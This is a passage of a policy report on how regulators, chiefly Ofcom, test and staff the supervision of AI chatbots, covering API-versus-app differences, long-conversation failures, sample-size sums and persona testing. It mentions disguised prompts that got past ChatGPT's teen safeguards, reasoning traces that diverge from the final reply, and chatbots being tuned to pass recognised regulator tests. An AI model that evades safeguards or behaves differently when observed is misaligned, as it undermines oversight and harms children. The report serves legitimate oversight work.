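Other research disagrees on whether models behave worse through the API or in the app, so nobody can apply a standard correction. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) tested seven models with psychological questionnaires and found the API versions less hostile, although the researchers had expected the apps to have stronger safeguards. Questionnaires are an odd way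 to examine a chatbot, but the direction of the result is still useful.

The gap between a model's API and its web version can also appear suddenly. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes repeated tests in which models scored a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, a version of Grok gave the claim about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, the API still gave a steady 75, but the web average had fallen to 5.5, with many zeros. The web version had probably become more sensible, but a regulator watching only the API would have missed the change.

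Inside access can reveal failures that neither route shows. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show users only a summary of it. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (Kasu, Lukas and Poppi, 2026) compared the reasoning with the visible reply across 6,750 conversation turns, using three models under persistent pressure from an attacker. Sometimes a harmful reply followed safe reasoning. A model that had adopted an unsafe position early in a conversation could also look much like a safe one if testers counted only its final refusals. Knowing which of these happened would help a regulator decide whether a company's proposed fix addresses the right fault.

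### Failures that appear only in long conversations

Most safety tests consist of one question and one graded answer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that tests of longer exchanges commonly run three to ten turns. It also describes much longer tests, in which a model's safety on the first turn did not reliably predict how it behaved later.

The danger may also lie in the conversation as a whole. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) includes conversations that start innocently and become dangerous only after several turns. In its published examples, only Claude Opus 4.5 consistently refused and gave a clear reason once the danger became explicit. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that grading each turn separately can make a system look compliant while missing an unsafe conversation.

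Kirgis and colleagues found that, in the app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested getting outside help at similar average rates. But ChatGPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and then less and less, even as the simulated user's problems continued, while ChatGPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. A five-turn test would probably have favoured ChatGPT-4o. Even ChatGPT-5 had trouble with context. When one simulated user said that they had called a crisis line and were now in an ambulance, then at the hospital, ChatGPT-5 carried on chatting encouragingly.

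The study used 14 conversations for each version, with two models that are now old, so the results are weak evidence about today's chatbots. The warning about method still applies, particularly to companion chatbots, whose users may talk for hours.

### How many outputs a test needs

To illustrate the scale of routine testing, suppose a regulator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a certain kind of prompt less than once in 1,000 attempts.

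If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one reply is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent replies are all harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The tester needs enough replies that a chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1% would get through without a single failure no more than 5% of the time:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995

Testers often use the rule that if n attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. Stricter targets therefore require many more attempts. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion this way would take about three billion attempts, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). For a rate of 1%, about 300 attempts are enough, a figure that also appears in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which concerns models that reproduce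 passages from books.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that heavy use makes rare failures nearly certain to occur. A chatbot that gives a harmful reply to one in 1,000 prompts of a given kind, and answers a million of them a day, would give about 1,000 harmful replies a day.

If the regulator tests five harms, such as self-harm and sexual content, on three types of account (a 13-year-old's, a 16-year-old's and an adult's), it needs 2,995 outputs for each of the 15 combinations, or about 45,000 in total. If software grades all of them and people read 10%, at two minutes each, the reading takes about 150 hours. Testing eight versions of the model a year would take about 1,200 hours of reading, or roughly three-quarters of one full-time job.

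Collecting the outputs through the app would be slow but possible. At Wang and colleagues' limit of 150 queries every three hours, 45,000 queries would take about 37 days of continuous running, or less if the regulator ran several sessions at once. The figure of eight versions a year is also an assumption. If the regulator retested every week instead, reading the outputs would take nearly five full-time staff for a single chatbot.

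### What the sum leaves out

The example understates the testing a regulator would need in several ways. It gives 95% confidence for each of the 15 combinations separately. If all 15 had a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, there would be a better than even chance that at least one passed by luck. To be 95% sure about all 15 together, the tester would need about 5,700 outputs for each, or about 85,500 in total.

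The example also relies on the grading software, because people read only about 300 outputs per combination, which on their own can rule out a failure rate of 1% but not 0.1%. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 of their software's marks by hand and agreed with 98.7%. That is good for questions that mostly have a definite answer, but the 1.3% they disagreed with is 13 times the failure rate in the example. False alarms do limited damage, because people can read every output the software flags. Missed failures are worse. If the software caught only four in five failures, the regulator would need about 3,750 outputs per combination.

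Realistic prompts are harder to obtain than extra outputs. The calculation doesn't account for prompts that the tester did not think of, and 3,000 polite questions about self-harm reveal little about how a chatbot answers a distressed teenager who writes in slang and misspells many words. Companies' own logs are the best source of real prompts, which is a strong reason to ask for inside access. The regulator also needs to keep changing its prompts, since a company could otherwise tune its chatbot to pass the test.

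Checking long conversations would exceed the testing budget. If each of the 2,995 attempts became a 20-turn conversation, the total would be about 900,000 replies, and reading a tenth of them at the same pace would take about 3,000 hours per version instead of 150. Testers cannot avoid this extra work by counting each reply as a separate attempt, because replies depend on earlier ones in the same conversation. Finding no failures puts an upper limit on the risk of a longer sequence only with further assumptions about how failures arise, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) explains for AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

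Supervision also requires legal work. If the tests produce 50 doubtful replies per version, and a lawyer and a child protection specialist each spend two hours on every reply, the review takes 200 hours, more than the routine reading. Some tests need legal protection before they begin, because making an indecent image of a child is a crime in Britain. If a case reaches court, the regulator must also show that its test accounts were realistic, it kept every result and its graders were consistent.

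Proving that a failure exists takes far less testing than proving that it is rare, which helps a regulator building a case. A failure that happens 5% of the time will almost certainly turn up within 100 attempts, and one well-recorded example may justify an information notice. But a test that finds no failures cannot show that a chatbot never fails. When researchers in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) sampled a model's replies and found no harmful ones, the standard calculation could not distinguish a failure rate of zero from a very small one.

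This is why routine testing may be the cheaper part of supervision. Once an engineer has built the test, each new version adds computer time and perhaps 150 hours of reading. The same software can test several chatbots, but expert time is harder to spread across products. Experts have to write convincing prompts for each kind of user, follow the long conversations, decide which replies matter legally, and defend the results against a company's engineers.

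A regulator could pass much of the routine work to the company, which already has the logs, the computing power and full access to its own system. The regulator's staff would then check the company's method, rerun a sample through the app with prompts the company has not seen, and ask the company about any differences in the results.

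## How many specialists the regulators employ

Ofcom's figures for its online safety and technical staff range from 27 to about 550, at least partly because they cover different groups of people at different times.

| Figure | Date | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,676 | 31 March 2026 | Everyone at Ofcom, in full-time equivalents |
| About 550 | 2025/26 | Full-time staff in the "online safety directorate" |
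| 450 | May 2025 | People working on online safety |
| 450 | October 2026 | People "who were not there previously" |
| 189 | 2023/24 | Posts in the Online Safety Group, without online safety staff in legal, enforcement and research |
| 60 to 70 | May 2025 | Supervision teams |
| About 70 | Early 2026 | Compliance team |
| About 50 | Early 2026 | Enforcement team |
| More than 100, including about 60 AI experts | June 2025 | Data and technology teams, which serve every industry Ofcom regulates |
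| 27 | July 2026 | Data science and data analyst roles across Ofcom |

### Reconciling Ofcom's totals

The figure of 189 comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ofcom* (2025), a written answer to a parliamentary question. The minister, Feryal Clark, noted that the figure excluded people who worked on online safety in other parts of Ofcom. Seven months later, Kanishka Narayan gave a figure of about 550 in an answer on Parallel Parliament.

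Ofcom's budget suggests that the team grew more slowly than the two answers imply. Together they imply that it almost tripled in two years, but the online safety budget rose by 54% over the same period, from £47.0 million to £72.6 million, according to *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). An Ofcom employee costs about £93,000 a year on average, including pension and national insurance, so 189 people would have used less than £18 million of the 2023/24 budget. Much of the rest probably paid for lawyers, investigators and researchers whom Clark's figure left out and Narayan's may include.

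The two figures of 450 are harder to reconcile. Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told MPs in May 2025 that 450 people were working on online safety, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Seventeen months later, Sir Ian Cheshire told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Ofcom had gained 450 people. He may have been repeating an old round figure.

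If Dawes and Narayan used the same definition, Ofcom's online safety staff grew by about 100 between May and December 2025. Ofcom as a whole grew by only 68 in the year to March 2026, from 1,608 to 1,676. Both figures can be right if other departments shrank or lent staff. Ofcom did report planned staff savings in its older duties, and it attributed most of its growth to online safety. About 550 is therefore the best estimate of online safety staff for 2025/26, though nobody has published a definition of who it includes.

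The government has not explained how it decides what number is enough. Asked about this, Clark said only that the funding followed a business case in which Ofcom submitted its requirements.

### Supervisors and investigators

A minority of the 550 deal with companies day to day. Dawes told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that 60 to 70 people supervised about 50 companies, a mix of household names and small, risky services. That is little more than one person per company. Some companies run several services, each of which may have its own chatbot or image generator.

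These teams are meant to learn how a company works before any dispute begins. Dawes said this would help Ofcom judge the companies' risk assessments more quickly. The compliance team of about 70 described in *'It's harrowing': Inside Ofcom's investigations unit tasked with policing the internet*, Hoddinott's early 2026 report for LBC, is probably much the same group under another name. Hoddinott describes its staff explaining the rules to companies and attending pornography industry conferences abroad. These skills are useful, but they are different from the ability to judge whether a chatbot's filter works.

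Companies that refuse to change go to the enforcement team, which had about 50 people. In less than a year it had opened investigations into 30 companies, covering 96 sites, and finished seven of the investigations. Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's director of enforcement, told Hoddinott that she could keep 200 more people busy for ten years if Ofcom pursued every breach. She did not think this would be an effective use of resources, because Ofcom uses enforcement selectively, as one of several ways to get companies to comply.

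Distressing material also limits how much each person can do. Investigators see child abuse images and pro-suicide posts, and a manager in the compliance team said any of his staff could ask to stop and move to other work at once. Anyone planning to have people read thousands of a chatbot's worst replies would have to allow for this.

### Technologists

In June 2025 Ofcom (2025) said it had more than 100 technology experts in its data and technology teams, including about 60 AI experts. It did not define an AI expert, but it gave three examples of tools that some of its staff had built. One estimated people's ages from images, another checked whether speech was harmful to people with protected characteristics, such as race or disability, and the third put invisible watermarks on pictures. The speech checker is similar to the filters that companies put around chatbots, so at least some of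 these staff should be able to question a company about its filters. How many could do so is less clear, because the strategy document says "some" of the experts have direct experience of developing AI tools, while Ofcom's web summary says "many".

These teams serve all of Ofcom's industries, including telecoms, broadcasting and post. Ofcom was also using AI to plan radio spectrum and to translate foreign-language broadcasts that people had complained about. Natalie Black, who directed its AI work at the time, ran the group responsible for networks and communications, not online safety.

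No published figure shows how many of the 60 work on online safety, or how many work on chatbots or image generators. Online safety accounts for about 39% of Ofcom's costs, so an even spread would give it 23 of the 60. It probably has more, because Ofcom (2026) says that many of its technical experts work across online safety. A reasonable guess is between 25 and 45. Those people also cover age checks, content moderation and recommender systems, so the number who spend most of their time on generative AI is likely to be much smaller.

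The 2026 strategy describes what Ofcom's technical experts do, including in its testing lab, but that description does not update the 2025 headcount. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the number of AI experts rose or fell in a year when public use of AI tools jumped. The strategy reports that more than half of British adults now use them, up from 31% in 2024.

The figures of 27 and 60 measure different things. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) gives the figure of 27 in reply to a member of the public who asked for the number of staff in data science and data analyst roles, then told Ofcom that anyone with "data" in their job title would do. That count would not necessarily include a machine-learning engineer, or whoever filled the post advertised in Ofcom's *Senior AI/ML Technology Advisor*, which does not have "data" in its title. The reply covers only one of the three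 years requested, so it shows no trend.

That advert is a good guide to how Ofcom uses its specialists. The adviser joins the Online Safety Technology team, gives expert guidance to the policy, supervision and enforcement teams, and explains AI to senior leaders. One technologist can improve the work of many colleagues this way, by telling a supervisor which question to ask or a lawyer which answer makes no sense. But that person becomes a bottleneck when several teams need them in the same week, which is likely during a scandal.

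### What the money pays for

Ofcom budgeted £72.6 million for online safety in 2025/26, but its accounts attribute £88.8 million to it, up from £71.6 million the year before. The gap probably arises because the accounts charge online safety with a share of common costs, such as offices and computer systems, which the budget puts under other headings. Overspending cannot explain it, because Ofcom as a whole spent £4.6 million less than its £227.6 million budget. The budget is the better guide to what ministers agreed to fund, while the accounts better reflect what the work costs.

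Ofcom underspent mainly because it did not need the money it had set aside for litigation and unforeseen costs in online safety, so a shortage of money did not hold it back that year. It had, however, spent more on temporary staff in 2024/25 to cover short-term skills gaps in online safety. That spending has since fallen.

Across all the industries it regulates, Ofcom spent £9.1 million on audience and consumer research in 2025/26 and £0.4 million on a combined line for technological research and projects to use radio spectrum more efficiently. Staff salaries are counted separately, so the smaller figure leaves out most of the work of Ofcom's own engineers. Even so, Ofcom spends far more on outside research about people than about technology. Surveys can show how many children use a chatbot for company, but they can't show what the chatbot says to them after an hour.

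Ofcom used to fund its online safety work from radio spectrum licence fees, but from 2026/27 the industry pays, through fees that cannot exceed Ofcom's costs. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* sets the threshold for paying at £250 million of qualifying worldwide revenue and exempts companies that earn less than £10 million from UK users. Ofcom could therefore hire more specialists at no cost to the taxpayer.

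Ofcom's workload is growing too. Griffiths (2026) wrote in May, in *Making life safer online*, that Ofcom was enforcing the Act while bringing its remaining parts into operation and preparing for new laws. A year earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had reminded Dawes that she told the committee's predecessor Ofcom had the resources for its existing work on AI but would face problems if asked to do more. Dawes replied that nobody was asking it to do more on AI specifically. That is no longer true, since ministers now have the power to bring standalone chatbots under the Act. By Dawes's earlier reasoning, Ofcom will need more people when they use that power.

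### Pay and recruitment

Half of Ofcom's staff received less than £65,774 in pay and benefits in 2025/26, excluding pensions, and a quarter received more than £89,836. Ofcom does not publish separate averages for engineers. It also withheld pay figures for its 27 data staff because it considers salaries personal information.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, competes for the same people. Its 2025 job adverts offered researchers and engineers total packages from about £65,000 to £145,000, depending on experience. A junior specialist there could start at about Ofcom's median pay, and an experienced one could earn more than twice that. The leading AI companies pay their senior researchers several times as much as either body does.

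Ofcom says it attracts and keeps technical experts by offering hands-on work on real regulatory problems and the chance to influence the outcome (Ofcom, 2026). It does not try to compete on salary. The offer evidently appeals to some people, because Ofcom's overall staff turnover was only 7.6% in 2025/26. But that figure covers all staff, not just technical experts, and machine-learning engineers have unusually well-paid alternatives.

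Recruits from the industry bring knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but few hold senior posts. Dawes told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that two of Ofcom's online safety directors had worked in the industry. She believed that more of the online safety staff had come from charities, the National Crime Agency and other regulators. Those recruits know how abusers and distressed teenagers behave, which matters a great deal when Ofcom designs a test, but they are less likely to know how a company tunes a filter.

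Ofcom also has to stop former company staff from working on their old employers for a time. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP on the committee, asked whether a former Google executive would be barred from working on Google, and Dawes said yes, for a period. The rule guards against favouritism, but it is awkward for a small technical team because an engineer who helped to build a company's chatbot temporarily cannot work on the product they understand best.

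### The FTC, eSafety and the European Commission

The FTC has always had far fewer technologists than Ofcom. It had about 10 before it opened its Office of Technology in February 2023, and planned to expand to about 22. The new office was meant to support investigations across the agency, including competition cases, so only some of its time would go to chatbots.

The FTC as a whole has since shrunk. It had about 1,300 employees when Andrew Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and he told Congress that May that he was aiming for about 1,100. For the 2026 financial year it asked for $383.6 million, about a tenth less than the $425.7 million it had the year before. These totals do not show how many technologists are left. An earlier leadership with a larger budget set the target of 22, so it is not a reliable count of the technologists working there now.

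A small team suits the FTC's case-by-case method better than it would suit Ofcom's, but it has little capacity to monitor other companies while it works on a case.

eSafety's staff formally work for the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the country's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, which makes them harder to count separately. In 2023 the Australian government raised eSafety's core funding to about A$42.5 million a year, roughly four times the previous level. That is a little over £20 million, or less than a third of Ofcom's online safety budget. eSafety has since taken on Australia's minimum age for social media accounts, which came with its own funding and its own demands on staff. The core budget does not reveal how many people there can test a language model.

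The European Commission planned to have about 200 people enforcing the Digital Services Act by the end of 2025. That would be about eight for each of the roughly two dozen very large platforms and search engines it directly supervises. The Commission also has a separate group of technical specialists, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, based mainly in Seville. Its few dozen staff, including data scientists and social scientists, study how platforms' systems behave and help with investigations. Ofcom has 550 people, but the British Act covers 100,000 or more services, so Ofcom has to choose where to concentrate, as SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* (2026) points out.

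Of the four regulators, the Commission comes closest to publishing a headcount of algorithm specialists, through its centre. But those specialists also work on recommender systems and advertising, so it is unclear how many could analyse a chatbot.

### Whether more staff would mean better supervision

On the previous section's estimates, it would take just under two full-time staff to run a year of single-question tests on eight versions of one chatbot, including expert review of doubtful replies. Ten chatbots would need about 18 people, plus the engineers who run the tests and the experts who write the prompts. Ofcom could fill these roles from a staff of 550 if it made the testing a priority.

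Testing long conversations would take many more people. At 3,000 hours of reading per version, eight versions a year would occupy 15 people for one chatbot and 150 for ten, which is more than Ofcom's compliance and enforcement teams combined. Regulators could not plausibly hire that many, so any that want to test long conversations have to sample them, rely more on grading software, or make the companies do much of the work.

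The record so far suggests that total headcount is a poor guide to results. Ofcom had hundreds of online safety staff and about 60 AI experts when the Grok scandal began, yet by Cheshire's account it understood what had happened only after it investigated. eSafety, with a much smaller budget, questioned makers of companion chatbots three months before Ofcom opened that investigation. The FTC, whose technical team was probably smaller than Ofcom's, sent questions to seven companies a month before eSafety did. The laws that let eSafety and the FTC question standalone services probably explain their earlier action better than staffing does. A few capable people can write good questions, but checking the answers from seven companies, and checking them again after each update, takes many more.

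Cater's doubts about hiring 200 more investigators are persuasive for enforcement, because most of the extra cases would probably concern small foreign sites, from which Ofcom already struggles to collect fines. Those doubts do not apply to technologists. Ten technologists working full-time on the chatbots that British children use most could find faults that Ofcom now learns about from journalists, and would give every supervisor someone to ask. At the AI Security Institute's top rate of £145,000, they would cost £1.45 million a year in pay, less than a third of what Ofcom left unspent in 2025/26. One year's unspent contingency cannot fund permanent posts, and Ofcom would have to justify paying these recruits more than twice its median salary. But from 2026/27 it can recover the cost from the companies it regulates, so the harder problem will be persuading ten such people to join.

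## What regulators can test for themselves

Ofcom can check for itself how companies' products behave. Its engineers have a laboratory, and in 2026 its researchers set out to test Grok, ChatGPT and other chatbots. Ofcom publishes notices about such research, often in advance, so its plans are unusually easy to follow. Its results are harder to find, and in early December 2026 the publications listed on its *Safety technology* page included none from that year's AI tests.

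### The technology lab

The Online Safety Technology Lab is a physical and digital workspace. Staff use it to try out safety tools, such as watermarks and content moderation software, and can start an experiment quickly when a policy question comes up, according to Ofcom's 2026 AI strategy. The strategy gives no budget or headcount for the lab.

Ofcom's staff, for example, tested several common schemes for watermarking images to see how far somebody could remove the marks. These watermarks are patterns that people cannot see but software can detect. If an AI company marks every picture its generator makes, a platform can later recognise the pictures as artificial and label them or take them down, as long as the marks survive. The staff found weaknesses, and Ofcom wants developers to make watermarks more resistant to tampering.

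Ofcom published the findings in a discussion paper, *The Attribution Toolkit*, which also covers AI labels and metadata (the information attached to an image file). Ofcom then drew on its research on deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) to compare ways of stopping people from creating fraudulent adverts and to prepare a draft code of practice. So it can test a safety claim by experiment and use the results in its rules. The experiment would also help a supervisor review a risk assessment that relies heavily on watermarks.

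Testing a chatbot is harder than testing whether a mark can be removed from an image. A chatbot's answers can change from one attempt to the next, software can't always judge them immediately, and testers may have to pose as 13-year-olds.

Ofcom has also run randomised trials, which assign people by chance to different versions of a service and compare what they do. A trial published in April 2025 tested ways of encouraging children to choose content controls while signing up to a mock social media platform. Another, published in July 2026, tested whether children and adults keep protective default settings. These were proper experiments, but Ofcom controlled what the participants saw. It does not control Grok, which X can change during a test.

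Most of the lab's planned work on generative AI is research for policy papers. Its staff are supporting a study of how AI is changing search engines. The study is a sequel to Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), which covered Google's AI search summaries and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ofcom is also examining what companion chatbots mean for online safety.

A pilot in Ofcom's broadcasting work could matter more for supervision. Ofcom is testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to analyse content in bulk. A regulator would need something similar to grade thousands of chatbot replies. But the pilot's two trial uses are news content and online material related to the prominence of broadcasters' programmes.

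### From hired researchers to Ofcom's own accounts

Ofcom began experimenting with fictional child accounts before the Online Safety Act became law. Earlier research had shown that British children under 13 were seeing potentially harmful material, but Ofcom lacked good data on how much. The research agency Revealing Reality ran a trial of such accounts for Ofcom and described it in *Avatar Methodology Pilot* (2023).

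Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), since updated several times, shows how the method spread. In December 2024 and January 2025, researchers working with an agency ran fictional accounts on several platforms, some of them posing as children, and sometimes followed or befriended other users. The following winter, an agency used child personas to examine app stores but did not open the apps.

For most of the 2026 projects, by contrast, the notice describes Ofcom's own researchers using Ofcom's accounts and devices. This suggests that Ofcom's capacity is growing. Staff who have run the accounts themselves know what went wrong and how to repeat the work, and an agency's report may leave out much of this.

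### The 2026 tests of AI features

Ofcom announced three tests of generative AI features in 2026.

| What Ofcom tests | When | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, and Grok within X | February and March | To support its investigation into X | Researchers use Ofcom-run accounts and record how the functions work |
| Search and generative AI APIs | Summer | To inform a report to be published by 26 October | Researchers send queries that could produce content harmful to children |
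| ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie | Summer to the end of the year | To learn how chatbots respond to different users | Researchers pose as teenagers and adults and follow a set protocol |

The notice about X and Grok appeared on 17 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom had opened its investigation five weeks earlier. Ofcom calls the work "research", a more modest term than "behavioural audit", and the notice does not state how many accounts or prompts the researchers would use.

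Ofcom ran these tests after X announced restrictions in mid-January on Grok's editing of images of real people. Its researchers could check whether the restrictions worked, but not how Grok had behaved at the height of the scandal. For that, Ofcom needed X's records or evidence that other people had saved. A regulator that was already running routine tests would have had its own record from before the change.

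Separately from the investigation, Ofcom planned more research for the summer and autumn into the content available to child accounts on X. The notice does not mention Grok in connection with this research, although a child on X could come across Grok's public replies.

The API tests were for a report that the Act requires at least every three years. The notice does not name the APIs. Ofcom's *Call for evidence* (2026) asked for evidence on how much harmful content appears on social media and search services and how often children encounter it. Researchers can send many queries through an API cheaply, but a model may behave better or worse there than in its app, so the results may not show what children see.

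Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) came out in October, within the deadline. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) summarises its main findings, including that personalised feeds are a common route to harmful material and that Ofcom wants the Act to give higher priority to content about depression and body stigma. The article does not mention the API tests, but it is very short and could easily have left them out. Ofcom plans to publish a revised register of the risks to children by January 2027, and could use the test results there.

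Persona testing of the four chatbots comes closest to what a supervisor needs. According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, researchers are creating accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and for adults. They look at how people sign up, how the chatbot engages them, how it responds to prompts and what safety controls it offers. The choice of products is good because it includes the best-known chatbot, two built into social platforms, and Talkie, an app from the Chinese company MiniMax in which people talk to AI characters.

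The comparison between ages is the best part of the design. If a 13-year-old's account and an adult's receive the same reply about extreme dieting, the company's protections for teenagers had no effect on that prompt. If the replies differ, Ofcom learns that the company can tell the two accounts apart and has chosen to treat them differently. Testing the adult accounts also matters because some children give a false age when they sign up.

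Ofcom expects to finish this work by the end of 2026 and publish its findings shortly afterwards, so the lack of results in early December does not mean it is late. Ofcom describes its November paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), as a discussion paper on how people in the UK engage with AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. The description does not mention product tests, and the paper is not an early release of the findings.

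### Whether the tests are good enough for supervision

None of the notices gives the number of prompts, so the size of the tests is hard to judge. Researchers typing one prompt a minute would take about 50 hours to collect the roughly 3,000 harmless replies needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 for a single harm and type of account. Ofcom could do that for a few serious harms but not for everything.

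Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* that Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, ran more than 2,600 Google searches from child accounts and analysed over 2,100 AI responses. It rated Google's AI search features an "Unacceptable Risk" for children, which Google disputes. Ofcom has legal powers and a larger staff, so it should be able to run tests on at least that scale.

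Finding a common fault takes far fewer attempts. On 2 December the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published tests of ChatGPT accounts set up for teenagers. One account, registered as a 13-year-old's, received a zero-calorie meal plan. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the share of harmful responses rose to 82% when the researchers disguised risky prompts. At that rate, a regulator making three attempts would miss the problem less than 1% of the time.

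The 82% figure needs some care, because the researchers were trying to get round ChatGPT's safeguards and chose the prompts themselves. OpenAI could reasonably reply that few 13-year-olds write like that. Ofcom would face the same objection, but could answer it better by basing its prompts on real conversations, which it has the power to request from companies. Still, a campaign group published faults in ChatGPT's teenage accounts before Ofcom had finished its own test of the service, which is a fair example for critics who expect outsiders to find problems first.

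The group also found that ChatGPT's alerts to parents did not consistently flag risky conversations and varied between the four countries it tested. Ofcom's protocol covers safety controls too, so Ofcom should be able to check whether the British version of these alerts works.

Ofcom's plan is weakest on repeat testing. Ofcom promises "regular research" on social media and video-sharing services, but the chatbot project has an end date, and the notice does not commit Ofcom to testing again after an update. Researchers may have tested the products in the summer, and Snap or xAI could have replaced the model by the time the results are published in early 2027. Some platforms have agreed to tell Ofcom about significant updates, which would give it a clear reason to retest, but X has not.

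A modest rerun would be feasible. If Ofcom held 20 conversations of 20 turns for each of five harms, on both a teenage and an adult account, with each of the four chatbots, that would make 800 conversations. At a minute a turn, one researcher would need about seven weeks, not counting the time to grade the replies. That sample would be too small to detect rare failures, but it would show whether a chatbot had become much worse since the last round.

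The notice does not specify how long the conversations are. Ofcom's plan includes "interaction and engagement", which could cover extended chats, and a person following a protocol can keep a conversation going more naturally than a fixed script can. Long conversations matter most for Talkie because people use it for role-play. If the published findings contain only single questions and answers, they will reveal little about Talkie's main risk.

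Companies may also recognise the tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A chatbot company could cause a similar problem without cheating if its staff took more care over accounts registered to a regulator. In its July 2025 policy on visiting online services, Ofcom (2025) planned to register any accounts it needed with its own email addresses. By August 2026, the older Ofcom notice allowed researchers, where necessary, to use accounts that nobody could trace to Ofcom when checking whether a few platforms were meeting their duties on illegal content. The chatbot notice has no similar provision.

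In that notice, Ofcom also tells four companies that it will test their chatbots between the summer and December, and on which age groups. It does not reveal the prompts, so the companies cannot prepare exact answers, but they could tighten their filters for six months. Children would benefit during that time, but the results would make the chatbots look safer than they normally are. Ofcom could stay open about its testing and make it somewhat harder to prepare for by announcing that it tests chatbots throughout the year, without naming the products or the months.

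Researchers follow a fixed protocol in the chatbot tests and record everything they do, which makes their findings easier to defend as evidence for enforcement. But Ofcom has described the purpose of this research as understanding how the services work. It has tied other tests directly to enforcement. For example, it tests age checks on pornography services only where it already suspects a weakness, and uses the results to decide whether to act informally or formally. A bad result in the chatbot tests does not automatically lead to such a decision.

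The law limits Ofcom more than its testing methods do. Ofcom has no power over many of these chatbots' private replies, so its researchers could document a dangerous conversation thoroughly and still have no breach to pursue. The findings could be more useful to ministers, who lacked evidence on some safety measures when they took the power to regulate chatbots. If Ofcom publishes on time, its tests could provide some of that evidence before ministers settle the new duties.

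### Safeguarding, terms of service and proportionality

In its notices, Ofcom repeatedly promises to keep its tests limited and tightly controlled, to protect researchers and minimise contact with users. Contact with users is a serious concern on a social network, because a test account posing as a 13-year-old may deceive real children who accept a friend request, or attract an adult looking for a victim. A chatbot test mostly avoids both problems, but researchers still have to read disturbing replies, a burden that software can reduce but not remove.

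The law against making indecent images of children also prevents some tests. In November 2025 the government announced plans to let authorised testers check whether AI models can produce such images. Its examples of testers were AI developers and child protection organisations, so Ofcom may have to rely on others' results for one of the worst harms it regulates.

Terms of service are a less strict limit. Ofcom undertakes to follow a service's terms unless it has agreed otherwise with the company or following them is "not practicable". Services often require accurate details at sign-up, so an adult who poses as a 13-year-old for Ofcom is probably already relying on the second exception. Ofcom could use the same exception to automate its queries where a company's terms forbid automation. It could instead ask for permission, but the company would then know which accounts to watch.

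Proportionality means a regulator should not impose a burden greater than the problem justifies. Ofcom's principles include a "bias against intervention" and a preference for the least intrusive method that will work. Proportionality is a reason for restraint in enforcement but a weak reason to test less. A regulator that opens an account to test a service puts almost no burden on the company, while an information notice can occupy the company's lawyers and engineers for weeks. Ofcom accepts that visiting a service is sometimes the more proportionate way to collect information, and it uses visits to verify companies' answers to formal requests. Staff time is more likely than proportionality to limit testing.

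### eSafety and the FTC

eSafety also tests products directly. In February 2026 it told the gaming platform Roblox that it would check for itself whether the company had kept safety promises it had made the year before. This is useful supervision, because it tests a specific promise after the company has had time to keep it. But Roblox's promises were mainly about protecting children from adults, and eSafety's best-known work on companion chatbots consists of legal notices to their makers and a survey of children. A company's reply to a notice can describe its filters accurately and still leave out the prompts that defeat them. eSafety could find those by running the approach it announced for Roblox on the companion apps it has already questioned.

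The FTC has run technical tests for much longer than online safety regulators have existed. In 2012 its staff examined 400 children's apps and found that almost 60% sent information from the device to the developer or to other companies. In 2017 its researchers invented about 100 consumers, posted their details online to look like stolen data, and counted more than 1,200 attempts to use those details. The FTC needed no company's cooperation for either project, and the second was a form of persona testing.

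Those skills would transfer well to chatbots, but it is hard to tell whether FTC staff are using them, because an agency that brings cases has good reason to keep its test results private until it sues. In January 2025 the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about the risks of Snap's My AI to young users to the Department of Justice, but it did not publish the complaint or the evidence behind it. Parents learned that the agency thought Snap might be breaking the law, but not what My AI had done, and other regulators had no published test to repeat.

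## What companies must disclose, and how regulators store it

Testing can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply, but a regulator that wants to know why usually has to ask the company.

### How an information notice works

An information notice names a company, sets questions and a deadline, and usually fixes the period the answers must cover. Companies sometimes dispute these details. According to eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), which officials prepared for a parliamentary hearing, the messaging app Telegram went to court claiming that eSafety had sent a notice to the wrong legal entity, but later dropped the case. X contested a notice about Grok's safeguards against pro-terror material, and a tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety.

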